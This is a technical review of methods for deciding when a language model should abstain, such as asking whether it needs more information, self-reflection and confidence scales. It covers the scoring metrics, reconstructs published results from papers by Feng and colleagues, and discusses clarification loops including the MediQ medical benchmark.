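# Deciding when a language model should abstain: asking whether more information is needed, and challenging its answer with other models

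## What abstention means and how it is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions even when they lack the facts. They write these answers in the same fluent prose as any other, so readers can't easily tell recalled facts from invented ones. A system abstains when it withholds its answer, for example by printing "I don't know" or by asking for a missing detail. Some methods retrain the model to abstain, and others use its internal probabilities to decide when it should. Two other families of methods do neither. In the first, the system asks the model whether it needs more information and abstains if the model says yes. In the second, other models review the proposed answer (the answer the model gives before any check) or argue against it, and the system releases the answer only if it passes.

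How well any of this works depends on what counts as abstaining and on which abstentions count as right. Published papers differ on both.

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree. A model may decline outright, or it may decline and then offer a guess, which the survey calls partial abstention. Software that acts on the output needs each reply classed as either an abstention or an answer, so someone has to set a rule for mixed replies. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a reply that asks for clarification but still answers as an answer.

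The survey groups reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the question, the model's knowledge, or human values. Refusals of harmful requests fall under human values and are a separate subject. Checking the other two requires different inputs. Wen and colleagues express answerability as a function of the question alone, and confidence as a function of the question and the proposed answer.

### A gap in knowledge, or a question with no answer

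A model has a knowledge gap when a question is clear and has a right answer, but the model would get it wrong. A question is unanswerable when nobody can settle it as put, because something in it is missing, ambiguous or false. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, since more than one film has that title. Specifying "the 2006 film" fixes the question but gives away most of the answer. The paper's example of a knowledge gap is a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. That question could also be classed as having a false premise, since no amount of extra training would supply an author, so the line between the two categories is not always clear.

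The distinction between ambiguity and missing knowledge still matters because the remedies differ. Ambiguity calls for a clarifying question or abstention (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026, *From Answers to Interpretations*), while missing knowledge calls for hedging or looking up the fact.

A test that catches knowledge gaps can still miss unanswerable questions entirely. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered a multiple-choice question with "D" and gave that token a probability close to one. The probability gave no sign that the model didn't know the answer, but five repeated samples revealed this by giving D, A, B, D and C.

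Goloburda and colleagues' instructions for building ambiguous questions include a clear and an ambiguous version of the same question. The clear version asks which club first won the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup (Juventus). The ambiguous version asks who first won "all three of those tournaments" without naming them. A model that assumes the obvious three without saying so will answer Juventus five times out of five, and its answer will pass the sampling test even though the question is ambiguous.

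GPT-4.1 answered 94.8% of 539 clear questions correctly, and it never asked for clarification on their 539 ambiguous counterparts. The prompt demanded only a short answer, so this result probably overstates the problem. But the problem also shows up in uncertainty scores. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 of them, and on average across five models, every one got worse at separating good answers from bad when ambiguous questions were added. Semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, fell from .589 to .444 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

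Repeated sampling can also lead to the opposite error. A model that can name both main factions in the English Civil War may alternate between them when asked for just one. A sampling test treats this variation as a lack of knowledge and withholds a correct answer, which is called over-abstention.

Not every ambiguity calls for abstention, either. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could mean the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, but Nahum and colleagues note that the answer may be the same on either reading. Detecting ambiguity also remains hard. Their detector generates possible readings of a question and measures how much they differ, without answering any of them. It scored 63.3 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect detection, while the best competing method that generated answers scored 60.9.

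### The alternatives, and the appeal of doing without a tuning set

Many of the alternatives score the model's confidence and abstain when the score falls below a cut-off. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or from asking the model how sure it is. Engineers can also fine-tune a model on examples in which "I don't know" replaces its wrong answers, or reward abstention directly during training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained with abstention rewards between 0.2 and 0.8 and a one-sentence cue in the prompt that signals the current value. Another method checks whether repeated samples agree, which requires no access to the model's internals. These approaches remain current, and *Twin Worlds* (2026) sorts existing work into fine-tuning, uncertainty estimation and agreement among several models.

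A model's repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten fresh samples, and that among high-confidence answers from two models, agreement distinguished right from wrong barely better than chance. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that a second model with different knowledge might disagree where the first repeats its error, though models with similar training data may share the same gap in knowledge. It also claims that one model's repeated samples reveal ambiguity, which is hard to reconcile with what Goloburda and colleagues found.

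Prompts and majority votes among several models are appealing in practice because they have no cut-off to tune. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the review and challenge methods, reports that the stronger existing techniques mostly needed a held-out set of questions with known answers to choose a cut-off or train a classifier. Such a set takes work to build, and a cut-off that suits one subject may not suit another. One of the paper's datasets was so hard that the model should have abstained on most questions, and a version fine-tuned on that lopsided set abstained on all of them.

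That removes the need for a tuning set, but finding out whether a check works still requires a test set of questions with known answers and a count of the results.

### Four outcomes and the scores built on them

The evaluator records the proposed answer to each question before running the check, marks it right or wrong, and then notes whether the system released or withheld it. Each question falls into one of four cells. The letters follow Feng and colleagues, and the numbers are an invented example with 100 questions.

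| | Proposed answer right | Proposed answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | A = 50 | C = 10 |
| Withheld | B = 20 | D = 20 |

B counts over-abstentions, and C counts the errors that the check should have stopped. All the usual scores are ratios of these cells, where N is the total. The last column shows how the same model would score without the check, answering every question and getting 70 right.

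| Score | Formula | With the check | Always answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (A + C) / N | .60 | 1.00 |
| Reliable accuracy | A / (A + C) | .833 | .70 |
| Effective reliability | (A − C) / N | .40 | .40 |
| Abstain accuracy | (A + D) / N | .70 | .70 |
| Abstain precision | D / (B + D) | .50 | undefined |
| Abstain recall | D / (C + D) | .667 | 0 |
| Abstain F1 | 2D / (2D + B + C) | .571 | 0 |

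Abstain precision is the share of abstentions that stopped a wrong answer, and abstain recall is the share of wrong answers that the check stopped. Abstain F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table shows this formula with the fractions cleared.

The two middle rows show that the check raises reliable accuracy from .70 to .833 but leaves effective reliability and abstain accuracy unchanged. Compared with always answering, both of these scores change by exactly (D − B) / N, whatever the values of A and C, and here the check withheld 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones. The check does discriminate, since half of what it withheld was wrong, against 30% of answers overall. But it doesn't discriminate well enough to be worth using when a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains.

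Wrong answers often warrant a penalty larger than 1. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022), a study of systems that answer questions about images, introduced effective reliability with an adjustable penalty c. A fully right answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −c. The paper reports results for penalties of 1, 10 and 100, while Feng and colleagues fix c at 1. With a general penalty, the gain over always answering is (cD − B) / N, so a check raises the score when c exceeds B/D. For a single question, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 91% for a penalty of 10. For any penalty, the highest possible score is the model's accuracy, here .70, and a system reaches it only by abstaining exactly when it would be wrong.

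### Recovering the outcomes from published scores

Papers tend to print the ratios and leave out the four cells. The cells are recoverable. Treat A, B, C and D as shares that add up to 1. Since A is reliable accuracy times coverage, and C is the rest of coverage, effective reliability (A − C) equals coverage times (2 × reliable accuracy − 1). Turn that around and work through the cells:

1. Coverage = effective reliability / (2 × reliable accuracy − 1).
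2. A = reliable accuracy × coverage.
3. C = coverage − A.
4. D = abstain accuracy − A.
5. B = 1 − A − C − D.

Then compute abstain F1 from the result and compare it with the printed figure.

In Feng and colleagues' challenge method, the model answers again after reading passages that support other answers. For ChatGPT on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they report reliable accuracy of .947, effective reliability of .306, abstain accuracy of .602 and F1 of .583. Coverage is .306 / .894, or 34%. Out of every 100 questions, the system answered 32 correctly (A) and 2 wrongly (C), and withheld 38 right answers (B) and 28 wrong ones (D). F1 recomputed from these counts is .583, which matches the reported figure.

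A second check needs only two of the scores. The model's accuracy before any abstention is A + B, which equals 1 − abstain accuracy + effective reliability. Methods that don't change the proposed answers should all give the same value for the same model and dataset. On MMLU with ChatGPT, most of them give values near .70.

The same check reveals a problem elsewhere in the results. On a propaganda-detection task, the scores for twelve of the thirteen methods tried with ChatGPT imply a starting accuracy between .36 and .41, but those for the version of the review method that uses separate models as reviewers imply .67. That version's abstain accuracy, .647, is also the only one for the task that is not a multiple of .005, the step size that a test of 200 questions would produce. Its row is therefore very unlikely to describe the same questions as the others. The cause is unclear, though it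 may be a copying error. The row contains the highest reliable accuracy that Feng and colleagues report for the task, but it is too doubtful to use as evidence.

Rounding makes the recovered coverage unreliable when reliable accuracy is close to .5, because the divisor is then close to zero. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, one baseline on MMLU has reliable accuracy of .498 and effective reliability of −.002. Because both figures are rounded to three decimals, coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 83%. Using F1 avoids this problem. Since B + C is 1 − abstain accuracy, D = F1 × (1 − abstain accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)). Then A = abstain accuracy − D, and C = A − effective reliability. For this baseline, the formulas give a coverage of 53% and a reliable accuracy of .498, which matches the reported value.

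### What a high reliable accuracy can hide

The challenge method reached a reliable accuracy of .947, but the recovered cells show that it withheld 38 of the roughly 70 right answers ChatGPT had per 100 questions. With no check, effective reliability would have been about .41 instead of .306, and abstain accuracy about .70 instead of .602. The check is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good (B/D again). That is easily true in medicine or law, but may not be for a trivia assistant.

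Reliable accuracy leaves B and D out of its formula, so it does not measure any of this. A system can raise it by answering only the questions that are easiest for it. In Feng and colleagues' results for LLaMA2-70B on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, a baseline that asks the model for a confidence figure has the highest reliable accuracy, .944, but its coverage works out to only 3.6%. Per 100 questions, it gave between three and four right answers and withheld another 50 right answers. Whitehead and colleagues found a milder form of the same tradeoff. Their best image models were right on over 70% of questions, but when the models' own probabilities were used to decide which questions to answer, they could answer fewer than 7.5% while keeping errors to 1% of the answers given.

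Other scores have weaknesses too. F1 overrates blanket abstention when the model is weak: if a model is right on one question in four, abstaining from everything earns an F1 of .86. Effective reliability gives blanket abstention a zero, which still beats any model with a negative score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, apply the same plus-one, minus-one rule to 6,000 hard factual questions and multiply by 100. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, ahead of models that gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and they acknowledge that a model abstaining from every question would have come fourth out of 36. Newer models score well above zero; Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists GPT-6 Astra at 44. The same page ranks models by hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get right. A model can win that ranking by rarely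 answering, and the best score, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

AA-Omniscience cannot separate B from D either. The model is prompted to answer only when confident, so when it abstains there is no proposed answer to grade. This is a good reason to log the proposed answer before running a check.

### When the same score has a different ground truth

Feng and colleagues count an abstention as correct if the model being tested would have answered that question wrongly. The formulas in Wen and colleagues' survey have the same names but use human labels for whether the model should answer or abstain on each question. If all 100 questions in the worked example have clear answers, all 40 abstentions are mistakes under the survey's formulas, including the 20 that prevented a wrong answer. For the same responses, abstain accuracy drops from .70 to .50 and abstain precision from .50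 to zero.

The survey's formulas also penalize both a wrong reply and an abstention when a question is answerable but the model does not know the answer. The wrong reply lowers abstain recall, and the abstention lowers abstain precision.

Papers also define abstention rates differently. Wen and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of all questions on which the model abstains, while Itai and colleagues use it for the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Their over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. In the example, this would be 40%, whereas the share of right answers withheld, B / (A + B), is 29%. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* notes that AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, sorts its questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a model earns no credit there for abstaining from an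 answerable question because it would have got it wrong.

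## Asking a model whether it needs more information

### A prompt for deciding when to look something up

The more-information prompt started out as a way to decide when a model should consult outside sources. In *Knowledge Card*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) wanted to fill gaps in the knowledge of Codex, an OpenAI model, without retraining it. They trained 25 much smaller models on separate bodies of text, such as Wikipedia, biomedical papers and news, and gave Codex passages written by these models as background. Adding passages to every question risked distracting Codex with irrelevant material. One version of the system therefore appended "Do you need more information? (Yes or No)" to each question and added passages only if Codex answered yes.

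If the first reply was "no", Codex answered from memory. After a "yes", the program prompted Codex for the kind of information it needed, chose the small model that best matched the reply, added a passage from that model to the prompt, and repeated the yes/no question. In the paper's example, the question is about the senior senator from Tom Brady's birthplace. The model's reply is that it needs the state Brady comes from. It gets a passage that gives his hometown as San Mateo, California, answers "no" when the yes/no question is repeated, and then answers the original question.

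The prompt began with worked examples, in which questions that Codex could answer correctly without help were marked "No" and questions that it could not were marked "Yes". Without such examples, "need" is vague. A model might answer "Yes" because a source would be useful, because the question seems loosely worded, or out of caution. The examples tie "Yes" to one condition, that the model would otherwise get the question wrong, which is what an abstention check is meant to detect.

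To see how well this worked, Feng and colleagues grouped the questions by the yes/no reply and whether the final answer was right. The vast majority were "yes, correct" or "no, correct". A "non-negligible" number were "no, incorrect", where Codex declined help and then got the answer wrong. They concluded that models have a preliminary but far from perfect ability to know what they know.

Only half of that table is relevant to abstention. The "no" replies correspond to released answers, both right and wrong. The "yes, correct" group contains answers that were right after Codex had read an outside passage, and some of them might have been right without it. A model that answered "yes" every time and then received good passages would also have many answers in this group.

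The paper's election test is more informative. It includes 88 races from the 2022 US midterms in which the incumbent was not re-elected. Codex named the right winner in one race on its own, and in 77 with the yes/no prompt and an automatically chosen small model. After a "no", Codex has only its own memory to use, so it must have answered "yes" in roughly 76 races or more. With worked examples, the prompt can therefore lead the model to request information about events that weren't in its training data. The test can't show whether Codex would have answered "no" when it needed no help, because it was likely to get each of the 88 races wrong on its own.

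The wording of the question also affects the model's reply. Feng and colleagues tried two paraphrases of the original question, "Is more information needed here?" and "Would you like additional information?", on a misinformation task. All three versions got the same reply in 79.9% of cases, so the wording changed the decision in about one case in five. They suggest asking in several ways and pooling the replies.

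### The same question as a rule for abstaining

In 2024, Feng and colleagues turned the prompt into an abstention rule and used it as a baseline for their own methods. The procedure takes two model calls:

1. Put the question to the model and record the proposed answer.
2. Give the model the question again, followed by "Do you need more information to answer this question? (Yes or No)".
3. If the reply is "yes", withhold the proposed answer. If it is "no", release it.

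The printed template has no worked examples to show the model what counts as needing more information. A needless "yes" here can also discard a correct answer, whereas in Knowledge Card it only added an unnecessary passage to the prompt.

The second call doesn't include the proposed answer either, so that answer has no influence on the yes/no verdict about the question. A builder can therefore run the yes/no call first and skip the answering call after a "yes". This saves money in production, but testing still requires both calls to record the proposed answer.

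The rule can also produce a graded score. A model assigns a probability to every candidate for its next word, and Feng and colleagues use the probability of "yes" as the likelihood that the model should abstain. The plain rule takes the more probable reply, which amounts to a cut-off near 50%, but an engineer can use the score to set a different cut-off. If "yes" has a probability of 30%, the plain rule releases the answer, while a cut-off of 20% withholds it. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, and choosing a good cut-off requires a tuning set, which the prompt was meant to make unnecessary. If a provider hides the probabilities, the share of "yes" replies across several phrasings of the question is a rough substitute.

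Mistral-7B's raw score was a poor guide to when it should abstain. Expected calibration error groups questions by score, compares the scores in each group with how often abstaining was the right call, and averages the gaps, so zero is perfect. Feng and colleagues compared eight methods this way, and the more-information prompt had the largest error on three of the four datasets. Its largest error, .728, was on Knowledge Crosswords, a set of puzzles that require combining several facts. Mistral-7B was wrong on about 73% of these puzzles, but the plain rule withheld an answer on only one of 1,007. We would expect an error of .728 if the model gave "yes" a probability near zero on every question. A much lower cut-off might still have worked if the puzzles the model got wrong tended to have higher "yes" probabilities than those it got right, but calibration error doesn't measure this.

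### How the prompt did in the 2024 tests

Feng and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct), all from 2023 and far weaker than current models. They used 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, the 1,007 Knowledge Crosswords puzzles, and 200 news articles for which the model had to pick the propaganda tactic from four options.

The prompting baselines had the lowest average abstain accuracy, at .475. Methods that set a cut-off on a confidence score averaged .595, methods that involve training averaged .576, and methods that look for consistency, for instance across repeated samples, averaged .553. The comparison slightly favors the other methods, since most of them had a tuning set. Some of them also failed outright on the harder datasets, and those failures produced no score, so they don't lower the averages.

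A low abstain accuracy can also mean that the model is bad at the task. When a check rarely triggers, the score depends on how well the model does on the questions, although Feng and colleagues describe the two as independent. Asked whether it needed more information, LLaMA2-70B answered yes for about 15 of the 1,000 MMLU questions. Its abstain accuracy was .590, almost exactly its accuracy with no check and higher than ChatGPT's abstain accuracy of .546. It is fairer to compare the more-information prompt with always answering. Across the eleven settings with a usable result, the prompt averages .449, and always answering would have averaged .467.

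ChatGPT's result on MMLU shows where the loss comes from. The published figures are a reliable accuracy of .721, an effective reliability of .246 and the abstain accuracy of .546. Recovering the four outcomes from these scores, which the paper does not do, gives one set of whole numbers out of 1,000:

| | Proposed answer right | Proposed answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Said "no", answered | 401 | 155 |
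| Said "yes", withheld | 299 | 145 |

ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether it needed more information on 44% of the questions. Of the answers withheld as a result, 33% would have been wrong, compared with 28% of the answers released. Using the prompt to choose which 444 answers to withhold caught 145 errors, whereas choosing them at random would have caught about 133. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if a "yes" were unrelated to whether the model's answer was correct.

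If each wrong answer carries a penalty of c, the check scores better than both answering everything and never answering only when c is between about 2.1 (299/145) and 2.6 (401/155). Below that range, answering everything scores higher. Above it, the system's total score with the check is negative, so never answering is better.

The other two models had the opposite problem. LLaMA2-70B answered yes to fewer than 2% of questions on each of the three datasets where the prompt worked at all. Mistral-7B answered yes to 14% of the MMLU questions, and the answers it withheld were wrong slightly less often (48%) than those it released (50%). How often a model answers yes seems to depend more on its general tendencies than on its knowledge. Swapping one model for another is therefore likely to change coverage a great deal, even with the same prompt.

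### Two sibling prompts

Feng and colleagues tested two other prompts that need no tuning set.

In self-reflection, the model judges whether its own answer is true. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer, and the line "The above answer is: A. True B. False". The system abstains if the model picks B, and the probability of B gives a graded score. Like the more-information prompt, self-reflection takes two calls. Researchers still use it as a baseline, and *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) uses the same prompt wording.

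Generate-and-match works only for multiple-choice questions and takes three calls. The model first answers without seeing the options. It then sees them and says whether its answer is among them. The system abstains if the model says no, because an answer that matches none of the options must be wrong, so the model probably doesn't know the right one. A match is weaker evidence that the model does know, because test writers choose wrong options that look like common mistakes.

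The table compares the three prompts on ChatGPT. If a prompt is useful, errors are much more common among the withheld answers than among the released ones. The percentages are calculated from the paper's published scores in the same way as before.

| Dataset | Prompt | Withheld | Wrong among withheld | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | More information | 44% | 33% | 28% |
| | Self-reflection | 33% | 39% | 25% |
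| | Generate-and-match | 26% | 41% | 26% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | More information | 31% | 44% | 39% |
| | Self-reflection | 58% | 54% | 22% |
| | Generate-and-match | 74% | 42% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | More information | 36% | 32% | 33% |
| | Self-reflection | 26% | 55% | 25% |
| | Generate-and-match | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Propaganda | More information | 14% | 81% | 58% |
| | Self-reflection | 90% | 62% | 43% |
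| | Generate-and-match | 58% | 58% | 64% |

Self-reflection is a better check than the more-information prompt on the first three datasets. On Knowledge Crosswords and HellaSwag, the answers it withheld were wrong more than twice as often as those it released, and it raised abstain accuracy above the score from always answering. It did not raise abstain accuracy on MMLU, because it withheld 205 right answers and only 129 wrong ones. On HellaSwag, the more-information prompt did not help the system tell right answers from wrong ones.

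The propaganda task is the exception. In 22 of the 27 cases where ChatGPT asked for more information, its answer would have been wrong. This is the only setting where the prompt clearly helped ChatGPT, although it still gave 101 wrong answers without asking for more information. Self-reflection rejected nearly all answers on this task, and the 21 it accepted are too few to say much about.

Self-reflection's advantage also depends on a capable model, because a model that can't answer a question often can't judge whether an answer to it is correct. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, 49% of the withheld answers were wrong, and so were 50% of the released ones. LLaMA2-70B did slightly better, with 43% of the withheld answers wrong compared with 38% of the released ones.

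The share of answers that generate-and-match withheld varied widely between models. On MMLU, it was 6% with Mistral-7B, 26% with ChatGPT and 85% with LLaMA2-70B. Part of the problem is that many multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options. HellaSwag, for example, asks the model to pick the most likely continuation of a short description. A continuation written without seeing the four options can be sensible and still match none of them.

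### Why needing information differs from being about to err

Asking a model whether it needs more information catches an error only if missing information caused the error and the model notices the gap. Many errors fail at least one of these conditions.

Asking a model whether it needs more information can miss two kinds of error. First, the model may hold a false belief. Asked who won Alabama's Senate race in 2022, Codex on its own named Doug Jones, but the winner was Katie Britt. In such a case the model already has an answer, so it has no sign that information is missing. Second, the model may reason badly from complete information. An arithmetic word problem contains every figure needed to solve it, so "no" is the correct reply to the more-information prompt even if the model then adds the figures up wrongly.

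A model may also say it needs more information when its answer is already right. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and one that can rule out two of them is right half the time. The second model could truthfully say it needs more information and still give a useful answer. There is also no natural point at which more detail stops helping. HellaSwag's descriptions break off in the middle of an everyday scene, and a reader could always want to know more about the scene, yet one ending is usually the most plausible. This may be why ChatGPT's requests for more information on HellaSwag were unrelated to its mistakes.

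Self-reflection avoids the mismatch by showing the model its proposed answer and asking directly whether that answer is wrong. One weakness is that the model is grading its own mistakes.

Research on newer models also suggests that the choice of question matters. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. They scored each scale by how well it ranked failures above successes, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Effort or ability usually did better than confidence. On the easier tasks, the best scale for each model beat confidence by an average of about 10 points for proprietary models and 8 for open ones, though picking the best scale after seeing the results somewhat inflates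 these gains. Effort predicted failure best on tasks that involve a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence did best on recalling facts. None of the scales covered missing information, but the results are a reason not to rely on any single self-assessment question for every kind of task.

### Where the prompt should do better

On this analysis, the more-information prompt suits questions for which the model really does lack information, either because the question leaves out a detail or because it concerns an event after the model's training ended. Feng and colleagues ran a second set of tests on such questions, for which they held that the model should always abstain. They used one set of ambiguous questions and another about elections held in 2023.

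| Share of questions on which the model said "yes" | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 32.4% | 0.8% | 57.1% |
| 2023 elections | 12.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

ChatGPT asked for more information more often here than on any of the four ordinary datasets, where its rate was 14% to 44%, as one would hope. But a prompt that always got "yes" would score 100% on both rows, so the figures measure only how readily a model asks. To show that it asks for the right reason, we would need to test clear versions of the same questions and find a much lower rate of "yes". LLaMA2-70B's zero is easier to interpret, because the model answered that it needed no more information to report the outcomes of elections that had not yet happened when its training data was collected.

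Codex had worked examples and must have asked for help in most of the 88 races from the 2022 midterms, while LLaMA2-70B had no examples and never asked. The models and the questions also differed, so this is only weak evidence that the examples caused the difference. A handful of examples takes little effort to write, so they are worth trying before giving up on the check. The model may learn to always say yes unless the examples also include clear questions marked "No".

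Another option is to define "more information" in the instructions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, which tells the model to ask for clarification if a question is nonsensical, underspecified or built on a wrong assumption, and to choose a multiple-choice option only if there is enough information to do so. These conditions match the definition of an unanswerable question far more closely than "Do you need more information?" does. The separate yes/no call still has the advantage of avoiding possible conflicts between an instruction to ask for clarification and other instructions in the same prompt, such as a demand for a short answer.

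When a system supplies documents with the question, the prompt can ask the model to check whether they contain the information it needs. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages fetched for each question and told them to abstain "if the context does not contain enough information to answer the question". This is a narrower task than searching the model's own memory for gaps, because the model can compare the question with a text. As the title indicates, the approach fails when the context is misleading. A passage that clearly states a wrong answer contains enough information to answer the question, so the instruction, taken literally, does not require the model to abstain. The prompt also told the models to leave the answer field empty when they abstained. A builder who copies the prompt should change that line so that there is still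 a proposed answer to log.

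## Acting on a request for more information

In the 2024 tests of the more-information prompt, the system withheld its answer and stopped after a "yes". A system can instead ask the user for the missing fact or search for it, then test the answer again.

Whether the system should search, ask the user or stop depends on who has the missing fact. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of Georgia?" A search will find both Tbilisi and Atlanta, but only the user knows whether they meant the country or the US state, so the system should ask. If the user asks for last week's election result, the system should search, because the user doesn't know it. Nobody can yet name the winner of the 2030 World Cup, so the system should stop when asked that. If the model only answers "yes" when asked whether it needs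 more information, the system can't tell which case applies, so it needs a second prompt, as in Knowledge Card, to find out what kind of information is missing.

### The loop and its stopping rule

A loop that covers all three outcomes looks like this:

1. Record the proposed answer and run the check. If the answer passes, release it.
2. If it fails, have the model name the one missing fact that matters most.
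3. Send that request to the user or to a search tool.
4. Add the reply to a record of what is known. If the source doesn't have the fact, record that too.
5. Answer again from the enlarged record and rerun the check.
6. Repeat until the answer passes, the fact turns out to be unavailable, or the loop reaches a fixed limit. In the last two cases, abstain.

The hard part is knowing when the system has all the information it needs. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats a request as a list of details, such as a destination, a budget and a date. The system should stop asking once it has every required detail and none of the replies conflict. The paper doesn't apply this rule literally to its own test conversations, because doing so for open-ended requests takes a lot of resources and it is often unclear which details are required. Developers can list the required details for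 a narrow task, such as booking travel.

*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) describes a system that searches in rounds until it either answers or abstains. The system splits the question into sub-questions, fetches five documents for each, and labels every document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant. It keeps a record of the irrelevant ones so that later searches can avoid the same dead ends. A model then judges whether the evidence is enough to answer the question. If so, the system answers. If not, the model lists the gaps and contradictions, rewrites the query to target them, and starts another round. The system abstains if important gaps remain after the last round allowed, which was the fifth or sixth in the tests. The tests only scored how well answers matched reference answers, so they don't show whether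 the system abstains when it should.

### MediQ: a simulated patient who withholds facts

*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of a model asking a user for more information. It uses medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset and 140 dermatology cases. Every item consists of a patient record and a multiple-choice question. An "expert" model receives the question, the options, and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A "patient" model has the full record and provides facts only in response to the expert's questions.

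In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, a poor appetite and fatigue, and the expert must choose a drug. Her record also mentions hopelessness, poor concentration and weight loss. The expert first writes a short assessment of the case, then judges whether it is confident enough to answer. If not, it asks one short question, the program adds the question and reply to a log, and the expert judges its confidence again. Once confident, it picks an option.

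A simulated patient that invents symptoms would ruin the test. When the patient model answered directly from the record, the record supported only 56% of its statements. In one case, the patient reported starting insulin, though the record listed no medication. Li and colleagues raised this to 89% by having the model select from a numbered list of facts. If no fact on the list answers the question, the patient says it can't answer and tells the expert not to ask again.

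Li and colleagues first told the expert to pick an option if confident and otherwise to ask a question. Average accuracy was 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when the models answered from the same initial facts and couldn't ask. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 fell from 45.6% to 42.2%, compared with 55.8% when it had the full record. In most cases the models asked no questions. GPT-4, however, did better on both datasets when it could ask.

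GPT-3.5's logs help explain why asking questions could lower its accuracy. Many of its questions had no answer in the record, and it often repeated questions despite instructions not to. Removing either the unanswerable or the repeated exchanges from the log raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Removing the repeats and rewriting the rest as a paragraph of facts raised it by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the score without any questions. The model had collected useful facts but used them poorly when they were in dialogue form. Anyone building such a loop can easily apply the same fix.

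Later work also separates asking for information from using the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning on conversations about financial data. The training quickly improved the choice between asking and answering, but mistakes in the final answer, made after the user had supplied the missing detail, still limited performance.

### Ways of deciding whether to ask

Li and colleagues then gave the expert a separate step for judging its confidence and compared several versions.

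| Method | Prompt to the expert | When the system asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit choice | Pick an option if confident, otherwise ask a question | The expert writes a question |
| Yes/no | Are you confident of picking the correct option? | The reply is "no" |
| Number | Give your confidence from 0 to 1 | The number is below a cut-off |
| Five-point scale | Choose a rating from "Very Confident" to "Very Unconfident" | The rating is below a cut-off |

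They tried adding written reasons and repeated sampling to the last three methods. With written reasons, the expert explains its confidence in one sentence before giving the verdict. With repeated sampling, the program runs the prompt several times and averages the numbers or ratings, or takes the most common yes/no reply.

The yes/no, number and scale versions differed little on their own, and adding written reasons improved all three. Repeated sampling lowered accuracy unless the expert also wrote reasons. The best combination was the five-point scale with reasons and three samples. It improved accuracy by 22.3% over the implicit choice and by 12.1% over never asking, and closed 51.2% of the accuracy gap between having only the initial facts and having the full record.

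All three figures are for GPT-3.5 on MedQA, and the first two are relative gains. The main results are slightly less favorable: the best method scored 50.2%, a 19% gain over the implicit choice, and closed 45% of the gap. Llama-3-70B had far more room to improve, since it scored 58.5% with the initial facts and 84.7% with the full record. Its best result was 60.9%, which closed less than a tenth of that gap.

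Final accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how well a model asks questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of MediQ cases right from the initial facts alone. A model can therefore score well by guessing the most likely diagnosis.

### Why the five-point scale came out ahead

The plain scale did about as well as the plain yes/no question, so finer steps alone don't explain the result. One advantage of the scale is that it ties each rating to the state of the evidence. "Somewhat Confident" means that one option is more likely than the others but more information would help, and "Somewhat Unconfident" means that the evidence supports more than one option. A scale also lets the builder decide how much confidence is enough by setting the cut-off, whereas a yes/no question leaves that to the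 model. In MediQ, a higher cut-off led to more questions and higher accuracy, until the questions became repetitive or irrelevant.

A scale also preserves doubt when the system combines several samples. Suppose three samples give ratings of 4, 4 and 2, and the cut-off is 4. The average is 3.3, so the system asks another question. If the samples were yes/no replies instead, the two 4s would count as "yes" and the system would follow the majority and answer.

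Part of the scale's lead may come from tuning, though. Li and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and reported the best result for each method, but the yes/no version has no cut-off to tune.

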